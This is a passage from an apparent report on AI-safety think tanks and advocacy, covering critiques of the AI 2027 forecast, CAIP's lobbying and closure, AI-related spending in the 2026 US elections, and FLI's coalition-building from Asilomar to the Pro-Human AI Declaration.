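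They changed their minds mainly because of a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Other measures had shown slower progress than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

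An institute that publishes revisions to its forecasts lets readers see how it responds to evidence, but it risks ridicule each time it changes a date. The AI Futures Project would have avoided some embarrassing headlines if it had made vague forecasts, but nobody could have checked their accuracy.

### What critics said about the method

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the code behind one of the scenario's supplements, which forecast when AI would surpass human programmers. The forecast was partly based on METR's measure of "time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that AI can complete with a given success rate.

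The authors gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which this horizon doubles faster and faster. With their central estimates, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Another critic, Peter Johnson, cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The simulation's most likely date for superhuman programmers was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Because the model's results depend so weakly on present abilities, they reveal little about what those abilities imply.

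The critique also found that the team had fitted a curve to results from an AI research test but used its own estimates in the simulation. The critique then plotted six curves that each plausibly fit the data on time horizons. Depending on the curve, superhuman programmers would arrive within a year, within ten years or never.

The team accepted several of these points, paid titotal a $500 bounty and revised the model. Lifland still defends the exercise because he thinks forecasters have to use judgement where data are missing, and that publishing an imperfect model lets others improve it. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the code, which allowed critics to find the errors, but a weaker one of how the team presented the results, since many readers would have assumed that the calculations had produced the story.

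The way *AI 2027* was written supports the critics on this point. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its timeline forecasts late and made few changes to the story in response, because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work. The supplements mainly explained reasoning the team already had. *AI 2027* is therefore best read as the judgement of people with a good forecasting record, backed by some rough calculations.

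Critics also attacked how quickly events unfold in the story. Steve Newman argued that one bottleneck in AI research could hold up everything else, even if AI did the other tasks hundreds of times faster. Ryan Greenblatt replied that AI better than every human researcher would not have to wait for humans to do any of the work, though a shortage of computing power could still slow it. This dispute matters more than the choice of year because the speed of progress determines how much time people would have to react.

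The forecast has since held up better than the model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, including experts, had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's newer model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied for November 2026. The model had predicted too little progress in the near term, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why.

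The critique ended with a complaint that people were basing life decisions on a shoddy model. The AI Futures Project told donors that two people had changed careers after playing its tabletop exercise. Changes like these are a success if the forecast is sound, but if it is badly wrong, its errors do more harm because people have acted on them.

### Telling attention from influence

An institute can measure the use of its research at four levels. Publications show that the staff worked. Citations, downloads and visits show that people noticed. Adoption means a named decision-maker took up the idea, for example by putting it in a bill or a company policy. A changed decision means the decision-maker did something they would not otherwise have done. The table sorts reports from the two institutes and their readers into these levels.

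| Level | Forethought | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Over 20 papers in its first year | Two scenarios, supplements and regular forecasts |
| Attention | Over 100,000 views of its research | Almost a million visitors within weeks; Vance says he read *AI 2027* |
| Adoption | 80,000 Hours drew on it for its ranking of problems | The Centre for Future Generations consulted the project for its scenarios |
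| Changed decision | Geoff Ralston founded an investment fund for AI safety, by Forethought's account because of its research | Two players said the tabletop exercise led them to change career |

None of these examples is a law or a government decision. Both institutes are young, so this is not yet a failure, but it shows that attracting a million visitors does not necessarily lead to a new policy. Vance's statement counts as attention because it does not show that reading a scenario changed any of his decisions.

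Scholars have tried several ways of measuring the last two levels. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), Donald Abelson compared American and Canadian think tanks by how often the media cited them and how often they testified before legislative committees, and added case studies. Such counts are easy to repeat, but Abelson warned against treating visibility as influence. A legislator may invite an expert whose testimony supports a decision already made.

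Andrew Rich combined surveys and interviews with histories of legislative debates in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004). He found that research was most likely to shape a policy before politicians settled on their positions. After that, they mostly used it to argue for those positions. These methods can trace an idea through a debate, but people's memories are selective, and a survey about which institutes matter partly measures how famous they are.

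For *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked 155 decision-makers in mental health to judge real research reports. The decision-makers wanted to know whether they could trust a study and whether it gave them something to act on or a new way of seeing the problem. Work that challenged existing practice could still seem useful. This is encouraging for institutes with unusual ideas, although people may not use the research they call useful.

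An experiment is the strongest way to test whether research affects policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, describes one involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Random selection allowed the researchers to attribute the difference to the information.

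A think tank working on AI can rarely run an experiment like this. There are thousands of municipalities but only one US Congress, so there is no comparison group. Reminder letters are also cheap and few people oppose them, unlike a law that would slow a rich industry. The experiment shows that research can change decisions when acting on it is easy.

Even with good records, it is difficult to tell whether a think tank's work led to a policy. If three institutes recommend protecting whistleblowers and Congress then passes a law that does so, all three can list the law in their annual reports. Officials may hide where an idea came from, or credit a respected institute for a choice they made on other grounds. An idea may also take ten years to reach a government, and by then people may have forgotten the original paper.

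The most practical method is to write down a prediction before publishing. Suppose an institute proposes that AI companies test their models for secret loyalties. It should record which company it hopes to influence, who makes the decision at that company, what the company currently plans to do and what would count as a change. A year later, it can ask the decision-maker what happened and what else affected the decision. It should also ask someone who opposed the idea, because friends of the institute tend to give it too much credit. The result will still be a judgement, but donors can check it against what the institute wrote beforehand.

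### Signs of trouble

Research is probably failing to reach its users if several of these are true:

- Nobody on the team can name a person who might act differently after reading the work.
- The research agenda changes whenever a funder announces a new programme, and the staff struggle to explain how the topics fit together.
- Reports end with recommendations that nobody has turned into a draft law, a technical test or a company rule a year later.
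- The intended user first hears about a project when it comes out.
- Publication keeps slipping past the date of the decision it was meant to inform.
- Most citations come from colleagues, former colleagues and groups with the same donors.
- The annual report gives figures for papers and downloads but no example of a decision.
- The authors know that a central assumption is out of date but leave it in because changing it would take too long.

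The lack of a named user is less worrying at the start of exploratory work. In 2009, Bostrom could not have named an official who was waiting for a theory of superintelligence, and a strict rule requiring a named user would have stopped him. A director can instead set a deadline for finding a user, such as six months after the first paper. If nobody finds one by then, the institute should hand the topic to a group with better contacts or move the researchers to another question, unless it has a strong reason to expect users later.

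## Choosing advocacy

An institute that has a finding that no one is using can employ people to press for its adoption. They can do this in four ways, which need different staff and very different amounts of money. In the earlier example of the speed limit outside the school, a parent who asks a councillor to vote for the limit is lobbying. A parent who explains the accident figures at a public meeting, without asking the council for anything, is doing public education. Persuading fifty neighbours to write to the council is grassroots organising, and paying for leaflets against a councillor who voted no is election spending.

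| Form | Staff it needs | US law | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | People who know how a legislature works and can draft a bill | Limited for charities; no spending limit for a 501(c)(4) | Salaries for a small team |
| Public education | Writers, speakers and people who know journalists | Open to charities, so donors can deduct gifts | Almost any amount |
| Grassroots organising | Organisers who can recruit volunteers and keep them | Counts as lobbying once the group urges people to contact legislators about a bill | Organisers' pay, training and travel |
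| Election spending | Pollsters, advertising buyers and election lawyers | Closed to charities; super PACs have no spending limit | Often millions of dollars for one race |

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must disclose its donors. Few think tanks could afford to run one. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI industry's largest super PAC network spent more than $8.1 million against one candidate before a June 2026 primary. By comparison, MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in the whole year.

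### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) chose to lobby Congress. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, explained why in a fundraising appeal shortly before the group closed. A new president can cancel the last one's orders, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and a higher authority can overrule a court or a state legislature. Congress can overrule the largest companies, and it rarely repeals its own laws.

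CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, and soon afterwards much of the original team left. Green-Lowe had joined to write legislation but ended up also managing and recruiting staff and, until October 2024, writing all the grant applications. CAIP didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025, and it averaged about six full-time posts.

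The daily work was mostly meetings. CAIP's staff tried to spend half an hour every quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. They explained the risks and offered introductions to technical experts or to worried voters from the member's district. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. He estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one meeting could take up all of that time.

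CAIP tried to reach congressional offices that did not know it by holding panels on subjects they already cared about, such as AI in music or education, and happy hours where staffers could meet researchers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

CAIP also did something rarer, which was to write a complete bill. It published the first version in April 2024 and a second a year later, which it hoped would suit Republicans better because it relied more on private auditors and less on new bureaucracy. Under the second version:

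- Developers of the most advanced AI would have to submit to outside audits.
- A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found them inadequate.
- Groups of people could sue over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion.
- Wholesalers that sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales.

According to Green-Lowe, nobody in Congress had produced anything as comprehensive. Two groups of senators had published outlines of one or two pages, and the only bill to come out of them dealt solely with weapons of mass destruction.

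The four levels used above for research also work for lobbying, with meetings in the place of publications.

| Level | CAIP's record in just under two years |
|---|---|
| Activity | 406 meetings with congressional staff, eight briefings, 14 research papers |
| Attention | Over 150 staffers at the briefings; 46 appearances in mainstream media |
| Adoption | Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills; three quoted its endorsements in press releases |
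| Changed decision | None that it could point to; the bills it had edited did not pass |

About four meetings a week is a respectable pace for a team of six, but the three edits are better evidence of influence. They included giving a safety office more power and protecting its officials' financial independence. Outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered because CAIP followed Washington's conventions and never named the offices involved. Green-Lowe blames the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress, which is fair, since almost nothing else passed either.

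Some of CAIP's other claims are weaker. One of the two candidates it endorsed, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI companies a letter that echoed wording from CAIP's candidate survey. He may have taken the wording from CAIP, or both may have used phrases that were common at the time. CAIP also credited itself with friendlier press coverage of AI safety, although many other groups were talking to the same journalists.

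The Nucleic Acid Screening Act is a more telling example. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. This is little evidence of CAIP's influence, but it suggests that there were too few advocates for even a modest, uncontroversial safety bill to attract a second endorsement.

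Advocates in state capitals had more success. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 in California and worked with the New York legislators behind the RAISE Act, and both bills became law. CAIP would answer that Congress can override both laws, as the AI industry's largest political network wants it to do. Still, a group with two years' funding needs to pursue at least one decision it could win in that time. CAIP had begun to look for one. Its 2025 plan focused on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and safety planning by the leading developers, and CAIP had submitted 15 proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, which Congress has to pass.

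### Why CAIP closed

Green-Lowe's appeal gave CAIP 30 days to find more money. It didn't find enough, and it shut down in 2025.

Its staff accept part of the blame. They think their worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which left people in jobs that did not suit them and the team short of technical expertise. A reorganisation fixed only some of these problems. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early.

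One of them was Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, who left in spring 2024. As Green-Lowe understood it, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP too weak to succeed in the time left before superintelligence. He also preferred research, writing and forecasting to the work CAIP needed, and he soon joined the AI Futures Project. Green-Lowe agreed that CAIP would most likely fail but thought the stakes made it worth trying.

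Larsen's worry about time matters for the earlier worked example, in which advocacy took two years to produce results and the break-even median for transformative AI was 4 years. If advocacy takes four years instead, the break-even median falls to 2 years. CAIP had almost exactly two years and did not get a law passed. Lobbying that depends on trust between staffers and a new group may be slow, even though people with short timelines often favour it because research seems too slow.

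CAIP's staff also blame the funders. The funders have published little about their reasons, so most of what is known comes from the people they turned down. Donors told Green-Lowe that other groups seemed more valuable, but didn't give him criteria. At least one donor tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do, then asked how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do far more good if they did.

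Neither side of that exchange considers how much the group changed the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong law is worth 100 units and CAIP raised its chance of passing from 1% to 1.1%. CAIP's work would be worth 0.1 units. A modest law might be worth only 5 units, but if another group raised its chance from 20% to 25%, that group's work would be worth 0.25 units. If CAIP had instead raised the chance of its law to 1.5%, its work would be worth 0.5 units, twice as much as the other group's. Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in a law's chance of passing, so donors rely on their opinion of the people involved, and a founder's early departure affects that opinion a lot.

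Funders who avoid advocacy have three main worries. The most serious is partisanship. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may oppose it out of habit, and later groups would find that hard to undo. CAIP tried to prevent this by working with offices in both parties. Its staff also argued that AI would become a party issue whether or not safety advocates were involved, so funders should ask whether careful advocates would ease the division or deepen it.

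The second is that advocates might get a bad law passed. CAIP chose Congress because its laws last, but that means a mistake could also last for decades. On average, Congress fully repeals less than one law in each two-year session. An expiry date in the bill would help, though a good law would then expire too.

Funders also fear that a weak group will use up meetings and goodwill that a better one could have used. CAIP's staff doubt this and point out that Representative Foster went to other AI safety events after visiting theirs. His case is weak evidence, since he is only one congressman and was probably interested already. But the staff also report that nobody they consulted after CAIP closed thought it had done net harm.

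### Counting researchers and advocates

The debate over whether donors neglect advocacy centers on two figures. Green-Lowe counted three researchers for every advocate, although a colleague at CAIP thought five to one was more accurate. The other figure is advocacy's share of AI safety spending, which is less than 3%.

The 3% estimate started from publicly listed grants, of which less than 2% went to direct advocacy. But donors often don't publish political grants, and the lists don't include individual gifts. CAIP's staff therefore adjusted the figure upwards and asked someone familiar with the field, whose best guess was 2.5%. If total spending on AI safety is perhaps $800 million a year, 2.5% is about $20 million for advocacy.

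The uncertainty is huge. CAIP's staff were 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%, and they put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion. Multiplying the low ends gives $4 million a year, and multiplying the high ends gives $300 million.

The figures also measure different things. Green-Lowe counted only people in AI governance. The 3% is the share of all AI safety spending that goes to lobbying and similar work by 501(c)(4) organisations, excluding public education. Most AI safety spending pays for technical research, which nobody proposes to replace with lobbying. Quoting the two figures together therefore makes the imbalance between policy research and advocacy look far larger than the headcount suggests. Even so, three to one is a real imbalance if good proposals lack someone to promote them, as the DNA bill did.

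Some causes of the imbalance have little to do with how people judge advocacy. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4). CAIP's staff estimate that this rules out about 38% of American giving. In 2025, more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them for advocacy. Grantmakers also tend to hire academics, who know how to judge a paper but may not recognise a good lobbyist.

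Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a few supporters can be enough to get a divisive applicant funded, backed CAIP, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and the youth-led advocacy group Encode. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which hired experienced policy staff and covers present-day harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones. Large funders may therefore object less to advocacy than to new groups that ask for sweeping laws.

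People who want donations to move from research to advocacy argue that individuals can do the most good here, because they can give where foundations cannot. But individual donors can see even less of a group's work than foundations can. There is rarely public information about whether a group has annoyed the staffers it met, or whether those staffers find its proposals realistic. A donor without contacts in Washington should at least ask for a confidential reference from an office the group has worked with.

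### PauseAI and building a constituency

The main argument for grassroots organising is that a lobbyist with no voters behind her can offer a legislator only information, which AI companies can also provide, and they have far more lobbyists. Legislators want laws that are popular as well as sound, and CAIP found that staffers often asked what other groups thought of its policies. In Green-Lowe's experience, a single university club could seem naive, but a coalition of 20 was harder to dismiss.

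PauseAI US applies this argument to a much more ambitious demand, a global treaty that bans artificial general intelligence and superintelligence until people know how to keep them safe and under human control. By 2025 it had more than 15 local groups, which hold information sessions and teach members to contact and visit their representatives. It reported over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

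Those 100 meetings should be read with the same caution as CAIP's 406, because they measure activity rather than results. There is also little research on whether voters change legislators' minds by contacting them, though some of it is encouraging. But grassroots groups should be judged partly on whether they grow, because their strategy depends on having members when a crisis or a vote comes. For PauseAI, the number of people who visit their representative a second time would be more informative than the number of meetings.

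A constituency also has opinions of its own. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Many people who object to a data centre near their homes have no view on a superintelligence treaty. An institute that recruits them will also have to work on electricity bills and water, or they will leave.

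### The 2026 elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Gage describes three camps.

| Camp | Main donors | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
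| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for leading AI developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it | Every candidate they targeted lost |

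Groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker. A tracker run by the writer Molly White put the total for all camps at $79 million, compared with Transformer's $72.3 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future started with about $100 million, but that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The group ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

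The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Safety groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

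Supporters of regulation did well in November, but the money may have had little to do with it. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First's network backed candidates of both parties, which allows a rough test. If its advertisements had decided races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. In these races, party predicted the result better than the source of the money did. Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won as Democrats, while four of the network's Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

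Public First's support may not explain the win of its one notable Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, because the cryptocurrency industry had also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026).

The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together should also be interpreted with care. Gage counts 11 victories from 11 targets, but that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so only ten candidates lost. Nine of them were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. A Democratic wave could explain those nine defeats, but not that of Jimmy Gomez of California.

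A network can inflate its win rate by backing favourites, as White shows with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Both AI networks had similar records before November. By CNBC's count, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, and all of Public First's candidates had won except Bores. Backing a certain winner can still earn the legislator's gratitude, but it does not show that a candidate can win or lose a seat over AI.

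Few people voted mainly on AI, either. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a pre-election New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. More people cited corruption and the cost of living, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

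The elections may still help to produce a law. Super PACs influence legislators partly through fear, and legislators have less to fear from an industry network that loses its competitive races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the vote, when Democrats seemed likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then the president's signature. In the example of a limit on AI research, passage by Congress was the least likely step. It now looks considerably more likely, and most of the change came from voters who were concerned with other issues.

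That complicates the choice between forms of advocacy. An institute could not have raised enough money to create this opening. But it can have a bill ready for the new Congress, with sponsors who understand it. CAIP was doing that kind of work when its money ran out.

### Donors who stay hidden

Public First's central body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), which does not have to disclose its donors. Super PACs must disclose theirs, but when a 501(c)(4) gives to one, the public record lists only the 501(c)(4). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs before the elections. Its only known donor at the time was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that nobody used it to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom Public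 First Action would not name.

This is legal and common. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the network's super PACs to counter the industry's spending, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". A group that refused to use its opponents' methods might lose.

The criticism is still stronger here than it would be for most campaigns, because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its own super PACs, but it also funds a 501(c)(4) that does not have to disclose its donors. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

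Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action have since reached $40 million, according to Gage. Disclosure alone won't resolve the doubts this raises about Anthropic's motives, because the company sells AI models and would have to obey the rules that Public First wants. It may sincerely want strict rules, or it may prefer rules that suit it better than its rivals. A think tank that campaigns beside Public First should expect legislators to ask which is true, and should be able to name a rule that it supports and Anthropic opposes.

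### When advocacy is going badly

Advocates can stay busy for years without affecting a decision. A director or a donor can look for the following signs.

| Sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The annual report counts meetings as results | Which words in a bill are different because of them? |
| Nobody can name the bill, vote or official decision the work is meant to affect | What is the next decision, who makes it and when? |
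| All the group's allies belong to one party | Who in the other party would co-sponsor the bill? |
| A political committee's win rate includes safe seats | How did it do in races that either side could have won? |
| The group's main successes are secret | Can a congressional office confirm them in confidence? |
| Founding staff leave within a year, or new staff arrive before the team agrees on a direction | Do the people who remain describe the same strategy? |
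| The group demands openness from companies but hides its own donors | Would its largest donors agree to be named? |

Some of these warning signs are normal in a group's first months. CAIP needed introductory meetings before any office would let it edit a bill, so having many meetings in the first year was no cause for alarm. If a group's second-year report lists more meetings but still no edits, the group should change its demands or the people it talks to.

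Relying on one party is hardest to avoid after an election like that of 2026. Democrats control Congress and say AI is a priority, so advocates can now achieve more in the time they spend with them. But a bill will probably need the votes of at least a few Republican senators, and a Republican president can veto it. Most of the Republicans Public First supported have just lost, which gives the survivors little reason to think that backing AI safety will protect them. An advocacy group that wants a law in 2027 should spend much of its time with those survivors, even though the meetings will be less friendly.

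## Choosing coordination

A Republican senator who would turn away an AI-risk institute may still listen to an evangelical leader making the same request. Coordination lets an institute benefit from that leader's standing. It also needs fewer staff than lobbying, because the participants bring their own members and contacts. But it only produces an agreement, which someone still has to act on. In the school example, the head teacher may get the bus company to agree that children's safety comes first, but the road is no safer if the company keeps a timetable that drivers can only meet by speeding.

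| Form | What the convenor supplies | What participants gain | Why agreement may change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | A guest list, a venue and a promise of confidentiality | Frank talk with rivals, and new contacts | Everyone goes home to the same employer and the same incentives |
| Joint statement | A text, checked signatures and press contacts | Safety in numbers for a risky opinion | Signing is cheap and binds nobody |
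| Coalition | Staff, money and a shared plan | Allies with other audiences | Members agree on aims but may block any demand that costs them something |
| Shared standard or scorecard | Criteria, evidence and reviewers | A way to compare companies | A company can ignore a bad grade if customers and regulators do |
| Division of work | A picture of who is doing what | Less duplication | Nobody can make an independent institute take the dull job |

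Division of work is the least visible of these. Forethought does this when it hands questions about military command to groups with better contacts. But some duplication is worth keeping. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both grade AI companies, and each can expose the other's mistakes.

### From Puerto Rico to the pause letter

FLI has been a convenor for most of its history. It kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 so that company researchers could talk freely about risk. It then published a letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, which thousands of people signed. Within two weeks Elon Musk pledged $10 million, and that summer FLI awarded about $7 million, most of it Musk's, to 37 research teams.

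Those grants are the clearest result of any FLI meeting, because FLI controlled the money. The conference didn't cause Musk's concern about AI, since he had already warned in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The meeting also didn't prevent a race. In December 2015, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google.

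In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered researchers and company leaders at Asilomar in California and asked them to vote on draft principles. It kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. This threshold gave the list wide support, but it also let just over a tenth of participants block any demanding principle. One of the principles is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI both signed, and their companies have competed hard ever since. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that did not bind developers. FLI still describes them on its website as its best-known work.

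The March 2023 letter was far more specific. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed. Pranksters also added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, which is why the convenor's job includes checking signatures.

No leading company announced a pause. Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and may have had no plans to start. FLI deserves some of the credit for the attention AI received that spring, but ChatGPT had been spreading for months, and GPT-4 came out the same month as the letter.

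One advantage of the letter over the Asilomar principles was that it named an action and a length of time, so anyone could see that the companies had not complied.

### A sentence that company heads would sign

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 22-word statement contained no demands of anyone in particular, so a company head could sign it and still approve larger training runs. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

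Still, the May 2023 statement made it hard for officials to dismiss extinction as a worry of outsiders, which the longer letter had not done. The statement also encouraged MIRI's leaders when they turned towards advocacy.

The British government's response is harder to attribute to the statement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety in June 2023, about a week after the statement appeared. But he had met the heads of all three companies a few days before it came out, so the government may already have been planning the summit.

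*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses the idea of an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise on a policy question, to predict when experts will persuade a government. Such a community is more likely to succeed if it has access to top decision-makers, if the subject is technical and has respected data, and if its aims fit those of existing institutions. The standard example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

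CAIS had the access but lacked the data, because nobody can measure the chance of extinction the way diplomats can count missile launchers. The nuclear experts had also agreed on what to limit, while the statement's signatories had not. Some signatories wanted a halt and others wanted to build faster than their rivals, so many of them would not have signed if a second sentence had said what to do.

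### Grading the companies

FLI's AI Safety Index, by contrast, doesn't need the companies to agree to anything. FLI's staff collect evidence about each company's safety practices, and a panel of outside experts grades them. In the winter 2025 edition no company scored above C+, and all got a D or an F for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture*, a machine-written summary. FLI published another edition in summer 2026.

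A scorecard can use competition between companies, because an executive who wouldn't agree to a pause might still want a better grade than a rival. But the reviewers mostly grade what they can see, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a document without changing how it trains a model. The scorecard is also only one possible reason for a company to publish a safety plan, since California law now requires such plans from the largest developers.

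FLI also campaigns against the companies it grades. Outside reviewers only partly solve this problem, because FLI picks both the reviewers and the criteria.

### The Pro-Human alliance

By 2026 FLI was looking for allies far outside technology. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a reason to do so, arguing that a technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. Transformer published the article after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and PauseAI condemned.

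FLI's own attempt began with a closed meeting in New Orleans. About 90 political, religious and community leaders came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would attend, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website retelling The Verge's report. The secrecy probably helped, since some progressive organisers might have stayed away if they had known that Donald Trump's supporters were invited.

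The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dated 26–28 January and released in March. Its 34 principles fall under five themes, which Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. The institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* names supporters as far apart as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also endorsed the declaration.

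Such an alliance has to compromise on which issues it covers. The preamble, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote itself, opens with machines replacing people as counsellors, companions and workers, then turns to childhood, family and faith. A teachers' union can support all of this without having any view on superintelligence. This breadth attracts signatories, but legislators can't tell from a signature which of the 34 principles the signatory would fight for.

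The members also have to stay vague about how to achieve their goal, because Bannon and Rice can both want humans in charge of AI and still disagree about which government agency, if any, should ensure that.

Finally, a convenor loses control of the message. The campaign group Ekō turned the declaration into a public petition. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" as the villains, but Musk paid for most of FLI's first grants. The declaration's own preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. This could offend some of FLI's older allies, since the Future of Humanity Institute began with the ethics of human enhancement.

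FLI then helped set up a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its five co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition divides its work into five streams: policy, technical design, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets.

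Its steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, Omidyar, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The committee includes no unions or churches, although such groups gave the declaration much of its political weight. These groups may come to feel that they lend their names while technologists and philanthropists set the direction.

The coalition also wants AI that is "safe, open, and fair", but safety and openness can conflict. Many people who fear catastrophe oppose releasing the most capable models openly, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Members can put off that argument while they discuss principles, but not once they have to support or oppose a bill. If Congress takes up AI legislation in 2027, the number of members that endorse the same text will measure the coalition's strength better than its total membership.

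### When agreement is weak evidence

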